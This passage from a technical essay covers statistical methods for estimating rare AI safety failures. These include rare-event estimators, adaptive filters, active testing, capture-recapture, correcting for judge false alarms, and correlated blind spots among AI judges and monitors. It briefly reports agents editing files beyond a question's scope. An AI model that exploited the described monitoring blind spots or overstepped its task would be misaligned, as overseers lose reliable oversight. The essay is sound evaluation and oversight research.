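*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses the same estimator but trains the modified model. The training makes the event more common and penalises the model for moving away from the original. It needs a search signal, a quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, but no examples of the event. For example, if the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command.

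Most of the tests used a simpler event, the appearance of a given token in a short continuation of a story, which made very small probabilities easy to check. The reference value is the sum of the probabilities that the model gives the token at each step until its first appearance, averaged over about a million ordinary continuations. It is accurate even if the token never appears. The rarest event had a probability of about one in a billion, and its reference value had a standard error of 1.3%.

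For events in 50-token continuations with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Random sampling needed about 92 million. Training the modified model takes far more compute than drawing 1,100 samples, and including it reduced the saving to a factor of about 950.

The method reduced computation by less for more complex events. When three given words had to appear in order, it used at best 1/35 as much computation as random sampling, for an event with a probability of about one in 800,000. For a three-word event with a probability of 0.26%, it used about 59 times as much as random sampling. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the accuracy target was so loose that an estimate could leave out 80% of an event's probability and still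 meet it.

A third method leaves the target model unchanged and moves computing effort between unfinished answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with N answers, each with a weight of 1/N. At set points during generation, it sorts the unfinished answers into groups whose members seem about equally likely to fail. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail.

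Suppose that, at the first such point, 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers look harmless and ten look risky. The evaluator copies or drops answers until each group has 500. The risky group still has a total weight of 0.01, so each answer in it has a weight of 0.00002. If five of them end in failure and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, because copying and dropping answers doesn't change the expected weight of any possible answer.

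The choice of groups does affect precision. In one test, a small model wrote toxic stories with a probability of about one in 80,000. Grouping unfinished stories first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score made sampling about 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling. Efficiency was 0.38 times that of random sampling with the toxicity score alone, and 0.18 times with random groups. Early in a story, the toxicity score is a weak predictor of how the story will end.

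Even with the best groups, estimates from individual runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation of about 160% of the true probability. The average over 40 runs was within 5% of the reference value, but that was partly luck, because the reference value had a standard error of about 28%. It came from about a million random samples, which would contain only about 13 such stories.

An evaluator can reuse this method's samples if the definition of failure widens. In another test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about six and a half times as common. Estimates from the reused samples were within about 14% of the new reference value, while estimates from two methods with proposals tuned to the old definition were about 60% too low.

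None of these methods corrects a biased choice of prompts. Using them on every prompt that passed a filter would give a more precise estimate of p1, the failure rate among passed prompts, but no information about p0, the rate among rejected ones. Evaluators also cannot assume that a tested prompt represents similar untested ones. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer to a request by several orders of magnitude.

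### Failures with no milder forerunner

Each of these methods depends on some sign that a failure is near. Subset simulation needs responses of intermediate severity, extrapolation needs prompts with intermediate chances of failure, and the methods for a single prompt need a search signal, a suitable steering direction or unfinished answers that look risky. These methods are no better than random testing at finding failures that appear without any such sign, and may be worse.

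In the running example, subset simulation can miss a failure mode. Suppose the evaluator can generate variants of the prompts, and a judge grades how harmful each response is. Slightly changed versions of mode A and mode B prompts get milder bad responses, so the method can approach those failures gradually. Slightly changed mode C prompts get harmless responses, so the only realistic way to find a mode C failure is to draw one in the first 1,000 prompts. About 90% of runs don't, and their estimates will be close to 0.09%, which is only 10% too low but includes no mode C failures.

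In the other runs, the response to a mode C prompt ranks among the worst at every level. The prompt's variants all fall below the threshold, so the procedure counts the original repeatedly. One such prompt adds 0.1% to the estimate, ten times mode C's true rate, and raises the total to about 0.19%. The procedure takes about 3,700 tests when it finds no mode C failure. The same number of random tests would include at least one mode C failure about 31% of the time, compared with about 10% for subset simulation.

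The consequences are worse for model Y because most of its failures are in mode C. In about 18% of runs, the first 1,000 prompts would include no mode C failures, and the estimated failure rate would be about 0.03% when the true rate is 0.2%.

Searches over answers can have the same problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that builds a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer is a modified version of the one before. Each step cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new answer by a rule that favours high scores on some measure. The method runs chains with different strengths of preference for high scores, then reweights the combined results to estimate probabilities under the original model. The paper demonstrates this on a small story-writing model,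 using a story's readability and its overall probability as the scores. Both can change gradually as the text changes, so extreme stories usually have less extreme neighbours.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports a test of this method on five given tokens in ten-token continuations from GPT-2 Small. The chains had about 1.4 times as much compute as Iterative Unalignment. The table gives all probabilities per million continuations.

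| True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| 616 | 619 | 600 |
| 11.5 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| 1.78 | 2.42 | 0 |
| 0.118 | 0.094 | 0 |
| 0.0144 | 0.0129 | 0 |

The chains found no events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. The usual diagnostic, Gelman–Rubin, can still be satisfactory because it compares the variation within each chain with the variation between chains, and chains that have all missed the event look similar. Like effective sample size, it is calculated only from the sample, so it can't detect events the chains missed.

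Markov chains might still be able to find rarer events, because the researchers in this test used the same range of preference strengths for every token and didn't tune it. Hit rates for the two events the chains found were only about 1.7 and 5.8 times the natural rates, so the preference for high scores may have been too weak. With a stronger preference, the chains might have found the third event, although this would not help with an event that the score doesn't predict.

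Iterative Unalignment also depends on its signal. If the signal is high for some ways of producing the event and low for others, training will make the high-signal ways more common and may make the low-signal ones even rarer. The penalty for moving away from the original model can't restore the ways that the signal misses. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to produce one token and then used it to estimate events that could also occur through other tokens. The error grew as they added more of these other tokens.

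### Comparing estimators that return zero

Zeros like those in the table make it difficult to compare estimators. Under squared error, an estimate of zero has the same error as an estimate of twice the true probability, so a method that never finds a failure can look reasonable. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of zero has an infinite error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that earlier work avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator in practice doesn't have.

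They propose a score that stays finite. If the true probability is q and the estimate is r, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = r.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when r is zero, and α sets how heavily low estimates are penalised relative to high ones. Leaving ε aside, α = 0 gives half the squared error, which penalises an estimate ten times too high 100 times as much as one ten times too low. At α = 1.5 the two penalties are equal. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times that for the high one. The penalty is always smallest when the estimate equals the true probability, so a method can't improve its expected score by shifting its best estimate in the safer direction. To average over events of different rarity, the researchers multiply each penalty by q^(α−2) so that the most common events don't dominate the result.

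*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses a stricter measure of error. It repeats each estimate many times and reports the 95th percentile of the error in orders of magnitude. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of repetitions gets an infinite result. This measure suits an evaluator who needs a usable estimate from a single run, but it can't rank two methods that both get infinite results.

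The choice of penalty can decide which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu compared estimators on small language models with one, two and four layers, for next-word predictions with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their own method, which is related to subset simulation, varies the model's internal activations instead of its prompts. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it did better than the strongest existing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the existing method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator therefore has to choose α according to how serious each kind of error is, and should do so before seeing how the methods perform.

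## Filters that learn from the tests they choose, and the use of several filters

Rare-event methods use the results of one round of tests to choose the next. An evaluator can do the same by retraining a filter on the failures found so far, which usually helps it find more failures of the same kind. But the evaluator has no results for the prompts the filter rejected, so retraining can't correct the filter's mistakes on those prompts.

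### A feedback loop in police patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop with a simple model. Each day, a police officer visits one of two areas, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of recorded crimes, and records any crime found there. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% of the time in the second. The paper proves that the second area's share of visits approaches 100%, although only 52% of the crime happens there. If the two rates are equal, the visits settle at a random split that depends on the starting record and early luck.

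Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because these enter the record even if no officer visits. The first area has 48% of the crime. By the researchers' formula, it gets 29% of visits if reports have 5% of the weight in the record, and 46% if they have half. User complaints could help in the same way in safety testing, though only for failures that users notice and mind. Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the data fed into the model can remove the loop. Inverse probability weighting does this, as long as every area keeps some chance of a visit.

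### Two rounds of the running example

Suppose the evaluator tests all 50,000 prompts the filter passed, retrains the filter on the results, and uses it on a new pool with the same mix of failures. The retrained filter, which is the one from the second section, catches more failures of modes A and B than the first filter but none of mode C.

| | First filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mode A failures found | 570 | 594 |
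| Mode B failures found | 150 | 240 |
| Mode C failures found | 2 | 0 |
| Failure rate among passed prompts | 1.44% | 1.67% |
| Miss rate on new failures with the mix found in round one | 15% | 5% |
| True miss rate | 28% | 17% |

Every figure the evaluator can see has improved, but the second round adds no examples of mode C to the training data. The third filter could be even worse if the evaluator labels all the rejected prompts as harmless to get more training data, because the filter would then learn from 100 mode C failures labeled as harmless.

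Now suppose the evaluator moves 5,000 of the 50,000 tests in each round to random rejected prompts. In the first round, the evaluator finds about 72 fewer failures among the passed prompts and one or two among the rejected ones. The chance of finding a rejected mode C failure is 40%. If these failures lie in a group of 1,000 similar prompts, as in the clustering example, the evaluator can use one of them to find the rest. Another 1,000 tests would cover the group, and a filter retrained on the results could catch most of mode C in the second round.

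In the other 60% of cases, the evaluator starts the second round knowing no more about mode C than before. The chance of having found a rejected mode C failure is 65% after two rounds and passes 95% only after six. Neyman allocation would assign far more tests to the rejected set, but even a 10% share of tests eventually breaks the loop.

Some automated red teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another, deliberately focuses on areas where earlier tests found failures. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first tries every category on a list of risks. It then gives more tests to categories that have produced serious failures, while still exploring uncertain ones and varying the form of the prompts. This protects against neglecting a listed category, but not against missing a failure mode that nobody listed. The researchers warn that the resulting failure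 rates do not estimate how common failures are in deployment.

### Active testing

An evaluator can let a filter learn during a test and still get an unbiased failure rate, by recording the chance of every draw. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Active Testing*. It works as follows:

1. A surrogate model predicts the target model's loss on every untested prompt. The loss measures how bad an answer is, and in a pass-or-fail safety test it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
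2. The evaluator draws one prompt at random, giving higher chances to prompts with higher predicted losses, and tests it.
3. The evaluator can retrain the surrogate on the result before drawing the next prompt.

After M tests from a pool of N prompts, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, gives the average loss as

(1/M) · Σ v_m·L_m, where v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)·q_m) − 1].

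L_m is the loss on the mth test, and q_m is the probability with which the evaluator drew that prompt from the N − m + 1 prompts still untested. The product (N − m + 1)·q_m is therefore the ratio of the prompt's chance of being drawn to its chance in a uniform draw. If the two chances are equal, the second bracket is zero and the weight v_m is 1. If the prompt had a tenth of the uniform chance, the second bracket is 9 and the weight is close to 10 in a large pool. The first bracket corrects for never drawing the same prompt twice. It is close to 1 when the evaluator tests a small part of the pool, and it falls to zero as testing approaches the whole pool, so that every prompt counts equally.

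The estimate is unbiased even though q_m depends on earlier results. Before the mth draw, the evaluator knows the losses on m − 1 prompts. L_m/q_m is on average the total loss on the remaining prompts, by the same argument as for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Adding the known losses and dividing by N gives an unbiased estimate at every step, and LURE is a weighted average of these M estimates.

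Kossen and colleagues gave every item at least about a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, which limits the weights to about five or six. In tests on image classifiers, they needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two easier datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of image. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. Losses predicted from the target model's own uncertainty were too low by orders of magnitude for some confident mistakes. Using a group of separately trained networks as the surrogate avoided most of these errors. In one experiment the best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, probably because its mistakes differed from the target's.

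Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models. They put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never retrained it. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 surrogate worked well for a 70-billion-parameter target, and the smaller Gemma-3 4B and Phi-2 also worked. The main tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, separating subjective from objective sentences, and detecting hate speech. With up to 400 labels, the typical squared error was 32% lower than with uniform sampling, which is equivalent to needing roughly a third fewer labels for the same error. The method also beat uniform sampling in most tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

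These experiments are weak evidence about rare safety failures, because they measured an average loss to which every item contributes, and even the rarest class, hate speech, made up 11% of its dataset. In the running example, suppose the surrogate gives each of the 98 rejected mode C failures the minimum chance of being selected, a fifth of its chance under uniform sampling. A run of 10,000 tests would then miss all 98 about 82% of the time, compared with 37% for a random sample.

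Free-form answers are another difficulty. The importance-sampling methods that Liu and colleagues found no better than random sampling were versions of LURE. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) avoids free-form answers by turning each question into a true-or-false statement, which wouldn't suit a test of what a model says in open conversation.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, improve LURE in two ways. They use predictions for the whole pool to subtract the predictable part of each loss, which reduces the variance without adding bias. They also point out that when the true loss is unknown, an item's chance of being tested should be proportional to its root-mean-square predicted loss, rather than its average predicted loss as in the original method. For pass-or-fail results, this is the square-root rule again. Their experiments used tabular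 data and images. Neither change would help with failures that are predicted to be harmless.

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) studies a problem closer to safety testing in how rare the positive cases are. Its method, designed for tasks such as matching database records, where there may be one positive case for every million negatives, updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive. It had a lower average error than earlier methods for the same number of labels. But it also starts from a model of which items are likely to be positive, so it depends on that model giving the rare cases a realistic chance of being sampled.

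### Repeated sampling of prompts that look safe

A filter can also learn which prompts to test again. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They collected five answers per prompt, then a separate set of 150. A hidden failure is a prompt with no unsafe answer among the first five but at least one among the 150.

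| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no unsafe answer among the first five | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Share of hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

The extra answers hardly changed the overall failure rate, but they doubled the number of prompts known to fail for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma.

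To choose which prompts to repeat, the researchers trained a predictor on each prompt's wording and meaning and the results of its first five answers. They scored every prompt with a version of the predictor trained on no other prompt of the same type. Collecting 150 more answers to each prompt in the top tenth takes about 74,000 answers for Qwen, compared with 738,000 for all the prompts that looked safe. The top tenth contained 2.5 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth would for Qwen, and 1.9 times as many for Gemma. Much of this gain came from resemblance to known failures, since ranking prompts by their similarity to the five nearest known failures did almost as well, at 2.4 and 1.7 times.

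About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top tenth. An evaluator who kept retraining on the top tenth would recreate the feedback loop. Broadwater and Broadwater caution that a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

Some of the hidden failures may also be the judge's mistakes, as in the tests by Angell and colleagues. In a check of 200 answers, a human reviewer found that about 19% of those the judge had flagged were acceptable. A false-alarm rate of one in 860 harmless answers would account for all of Qwen's hidden failures. If certain kinds of prompt tend to cause false alarms, the predictor may partly have learned to find those prompts.

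### What a second filter adds

One way to try to cover a filter's blind spots is to add a second filter and test every prompt that either one passes. Suppose the second filter has the same catch rates as the first in the running example (95% for mode A, 50% for mode B and 2% for mode C), and that within each mode the two filters catch failures independently.

Each filter finds 722 failures, and about 617 of these are found by both. Together they find about 827, so the second filter adds 105. Adding the second filter takes about 47,000 extra tests if the filters choose harmless prompts independently. The two filters together still miss 173 failures, including 96 of the 100 in mode C.

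A second filter can add more to the first even if it finds far fewer failures on its own. Suppose it catches 10% of the failures in mode A, 30% in mode B and 90% in mode C. Alone it finds 240 failures, a third as many as the first filter. Together the two find about 858, including 90 in mode C. An evaluator who picks the second filter by its overall catch rate would choose the wrong filter. Filters built from similar language models may well share blind spots, because different models' errors are often correlated.

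### Estimating what both filters missed

The overlap between the failures that two filters find can be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark and release the animals from one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's list as a catch.

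If two filters find n₁ and n₂ failures, with m in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total number of failures is n₁·n₂/m. The second filter catches 617 of the first filter's 722 failures, or 85%. The second filter also finds 722 failures overall, so if it catches 85% of all failures, the total is 722/0.85, or about 845.

The true total is 1,000 failures. Together the two filters found 827 of them, which leaves 173, but the estimate implies that only about 18 remain. The estimate is too low because the first filter finds mostly mode A failures, which the second filter also catches easily. The second filter catches 85% of the first filter's finds but only 72% of all failures. The filters are independent within each mode, but across the whole pool they tend to miss the same failures.

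Sorting the failures by mode would remove this error in theory, since the formula gives 600, 300 and 100 when applied to the average counts. But each filter finds only about two mode C failures, and the filters almost never find the same one, so the formula usually divides by zero. Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids this but gives an estimate of only 8 when each filter finds two failures and none overlap.

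False alarms push the estimate the other way. If a tenth of the failures on one list are false alarms and none of these are on the other list, the estimate rises by 11%. In the running example it would rise to about 939, which is closer to the truth, but only by luck.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured the effect of shared misses with AI agents' activity logs. Each main run replayed 316 to 353 recorded actions while the two programs that forward log data were shut down together for 15 to 45 seconds. An estimate from the two logs alone was too low by 54 actions on average, and its 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then compared the actions in either log with a third record, the changes that the agents had left in their environment. Shutdowns didn't affect this record, which instead missed actions that later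 ones had undone or overwritten. The interval then contained the true count in 269 runs. (Another 23 runs had technical faults. Counting all of them as misses gives 269 out of 300.)

The estimate can still be wrong without the intervals showing it. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the third record couldn't show. The intervals hardly widened, but they contained the true count only 19% of the time. Theodoro also measures how far two lists are from independence by dividing the true number of missing actions by the estimated number. The median ratio was 1.04 in the runs with the third record. For the two filters in the running example, the ratio is 173/18, or about 9.6, but an evaluator who sees only the two lists cannot calculate it.

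Replacing one of the filters with a random sample makes the two lists independent by design. In the running example, 10,000 random tests would find about ten failures, and the remaining filter would pass about seven of them. Dividing the 722 failures found through that filter by its catch rate, 72% on average, gives an estimate of about 1,000 failures in total. With only ten failures in the random sample, the standard error of this estimate is roughly 20%.

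## What reweighting cannot repair: judge errors and prompts missing from the pool

So far, the running example has assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. Suppose now that the judge still catches every real failure but wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. With Neyman allocation, the evaluator tests 7,315 rejected prompts, and about 2 of them produce real failures. The judge flags about 7 others by mistake. Each tested prompt represents 130 rejected prompts, so these false alarms add about 950 failures to the estimate. False alarms among the passed prompts add about 50 more, and the estimate rises from 1,000 failures to about 2,000.

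A simple random sample would give the same result on average, because harmless responses outnumber failures by 999 to one. An evaluator who tested only the 50,000 passed prompts would hardly notice the problem, since there would be about 49 false alarms alongside 722 real failures. Correcting for selection bias therefore makes the judge's false alarms matter much more.

The judge's false positives also distort comparisons between models. The measured failure rates for models X and Y become 0.2% and 0.3%, so Y appears to fail 1.5 times as often as X instead of twice as often. Even if none of the rejected prompts caused failures, an audit of 3,940 of them would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one flag.

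Published checks of safety judges report false-alarm rates far above 0.1%. In a human check of 500 verdicts, *SARSteer* (2025) found that the judge had flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge of agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe responses from agents without memory and 16.5% from agents with it. A judge would probably make fewer mistakes on the everyday prompts that fill a rejected set, but even at a small fraction of these rates, false alarms would outnumber real failures that occur once in 1,000 prompts.

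### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows how often the judge is wrong, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can remove the error. Let r be the share of real failures that the judge flags and a the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the measured rate is on average

p_J = r·p + a·(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

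p = (p_J − a)/(r − a).

Suppose a worse judge also misses a tenth of the real failures, so that r = 90% and a = 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate is about 0.19%, and the formula corrects this to 0.1%.

Dobi and colleagues show that the relative error of the uncorrected rate is a/p − (1 − r + a), where p is the true failure rate, r is the share of failures the judge catches, and a is its false-alarm rate. As failures become rarer, a/p grows without limit, while missed failures can lower the rate by at most the share missed. For a judge with r = 90% and a = 0.1%, the measured rate is 90% too high when p is 0.1%, about right when p is 1%, and too low above that. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions to minimise false alarms, as long as the model still catches enough violations.

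Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when *a* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. In the running example, *a* is about half the measured rate, well past the first threshold.

One reason for restraint is that the correction requires a precise value of a. If people check 1,000 harmless responses to estimate it, there is a 37% chance that they will find no false alarms, and the formula will then subtract nothing. There is an 18% chance that they will find two, and the formula will then subtract 0.2 percentage points and put the failure rate at about zero. Reducing the error from estimating a to a tenth of the true rate would require checking about 100,000 responses.

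When the measured rate is below a, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, sets such results to zero. The model had wrongly judged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar, so any measured rate below 3.2% became zero. Three errors are too few to estimate that threshold precisely.

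The checked responses must also represent the whole pool. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses to passed prompts but only 0.05% of harmless responses to rejected prompts, which averages about 0.1% across the pool. An evaluator who checked only passed prompts would subtract 1% from a measured rate of about 0.2% and get a negative rate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the checked items with the same known probabilities as the main sample and weighting them in the same way.

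A judge's error rates can also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the use of judge errors measured on one model to correct another model's results. This multiplies any mismatch between the models by 1/(r − a). On one set of biology questions, the same judge had an r − a of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and sharing the correction could produce a confident but reversed ranking. In the memory study, human labels marked 21% of the responses with memory as unsafe, while the judge flagged 34%. Correcting the judge's figure with the error rates measured without memory lowers it only to 32%.

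Fiedler recommends reporting r − a for each model, but when failures are rare, a high value gives little assurance that the estimated failure rate is accurate. The judge in the running example catches every failure and has an r − a of 0.999, yet it still doubles the estimated failure rate.

### Human confirmation of the failures with the largest weights

Checking the flagged responses takes far less work than estimating a. In the running example, the judge flags about 51 responses, 41 of them real failures and 10 false alarms. A careful person who reads all 51 can remove the false alarms without knowing the judge's error rate. An evaluator with time for only a few should start with the nine or ten flagged responses to rejected prompts, because these contain about 95% of the weighted false total. When its daily figure jumps, Pinterest similarly relabels the same items and sends experts the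 violations that most influence the estimate.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. On one Pinterest policy, the false-alarm rate was 1.9 percentage points lower for a majority vote of three reviewers than for a single reviewer. The single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the acceptable items. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human checker and a judge agreed in only 7 of 10 cases on whether an agent had edited files while answering a question. The human had ignored trivial edits, which the written definition counted. Failures with the largest weights should therefore have a second reader and a precise definition.

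That study checked ten verdicts per judge, which it describes as enough to detect a badly miscalibrated judge but not to set a tight limit on its error rate. Even if all ten verdicts were correct, they would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

### Failures that both the filter and the judge miss

Reading the flagged responses won't reveal failures that the judge called harmless. Suppose the judge has the same blind spot as the filter and calls every mode C response harmless. Even if the evaluator tests all million prompts, which eliminates selection bias and sampling error, the judge reports 900 failures for model X and 300 for model Y. Y looks three times as safe as X, although it is half as safe. The only remedy is for people to read unflagged responses, but 10,000 random responses from X would include only about one mode C failure.

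A filter's measured miss rate has the same weakness. Claude Haiku excluded 11.7% of the conversations that Claude Opus later flagged. If Opus had overlooked a fifth of the real cases and Haiku had excluded half of those, Haiku's true miss rate would have been about 19%.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a working agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the defect rate from zero flags. Part of the cause was the scoring form, which covered the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, but not errors in the cart or in confirming an order. Across 220 conversations, the judge described such errors in 114 notes and scored 113 of them under tone of voice. The final check didn't use these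 scores, so a more capable judge would not have changed its result.

Even with a better form, two language models may overlook the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers served as the answer key, weaker models scored too high because some of their mistakes matched the key.

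*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. In one experiment, 9 models judged the free-form answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

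Both studies used questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often a filter and a judge miss the same safety failure. *WAtcher* (2026) comes closer by testing ten models as judges of robot safety. At least eight of the ten models missed each of 26 hazards, though not always the same eight.

### What a second judge can fix

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the value of a second judge. If two judges make a certain kind of error at rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they make it together at the rate

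e₁·e₂ + ρ·√(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂)).

They measured an average correlation ρ of about 0.25 between the verdicts of 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. Suppose the evaluator counts a failure only when two judges flag it, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If their errors were independent, the million prompts would produce about one joint false alarm. With a correlation of 0.25, they produce about 250. That is far fewer than the 1,000 from a single judge, but it still adds a quarter to the true number of failures. This rule also discards every real failure that either judge misses, so it is safer to have a person review anything that either judge flags.

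Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations. Pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The two judges' accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

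Larger panels have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, by the effective-sample-size formula. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the study counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, on sentences that people often read differently.

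Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that all 67 models compared failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted.

Correlations also vary between tasks. Claude and Gemini had the most strongly correlated errors of the 36 pairs in Kohli's main test, at 0.60. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), their correlation was only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while several other models correlated at about 0.90. An evaluator therefore can't assume that two judges whose errors are independent on one task will have independent errors on another.

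Giving the judges better evidence can help more than adding judges. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to check factual claims containing a planted error. All three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent: about 3 times as often when the error was a number, and 18 times as often when it was a name. When given a trusted reference text, the three models never all accepted a false claim. For mode C, the equivalent might be the earlier conversation that shows a user's belief to be a delusion. But safety judges often have no trusted reference, and no judge can assess a response to a prompt that the filter kept out of the test.

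A second judge can still help people choose which responses to read. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), one judge flagged 62 of 400 responses and another flagged 49, but both judges flagged only 36 of the same responses. The 39 disagreements are an obvious place to start a human check, but checking only those would miss any failure that both judges accepted.

### Prompts missing from the pool

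An importance weight corrects for how the evaluator chose prompts from the pool. It can also correct for a change in the mix of prompts. For example, if conversations with deluded users become twice as common, the evaluator can double their weight. But reweighting can't account for a kind of prompt that is missing from the pool, because there are no examples of it to weight.

Filter bias is different because the missing failures are still in the pool. The filter in the running example rejects 98 mode C failures, and the evaluator can find them by testing enough rejected prompts. Suppose instead that the pool comes from a chatbot without memory, and the company adds memory after the test. A tenth of conversations use it, and the model fails in 2% of those. The failure rate in use is then 0.29%, but a perfect test of the entire pool would still give 0.1%.

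In *Remembering More, Risking More*, human labelers marked 83 of 855 responses unsafe without memory and 177 unsafe with it. These two conditions would be indistinguishable in a pool that records only the text of each request.

If a share u of future use has no counterpart in the pool, and the model fails on the rest at rate p, its overall failure rate can be anywhere from (1 − u)·p to (1 − u)·p + u. With p at 0.1%, even if only 1% of use is unrepresented, the overall rate could be as high as 1.1%. The evaluator can narrow this range only by collecting new prompts, for example from a limited release. A pool of earlier models' failures also lacks examples of any new behaviour, as with calculator hacking.

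### What a report should state

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides software that corrects a judge's score and calculates a confidence interval. A filtered safety test also needs a record of how the evaluator chose the prompts. Pinterest saves the sampled items, their weights, the labels and the versions of the model and instructions for every daily run, so that staff can audit any published figure. For the running example, a report could state:

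| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | One million logged prompts, with their dates, source and exclusions |
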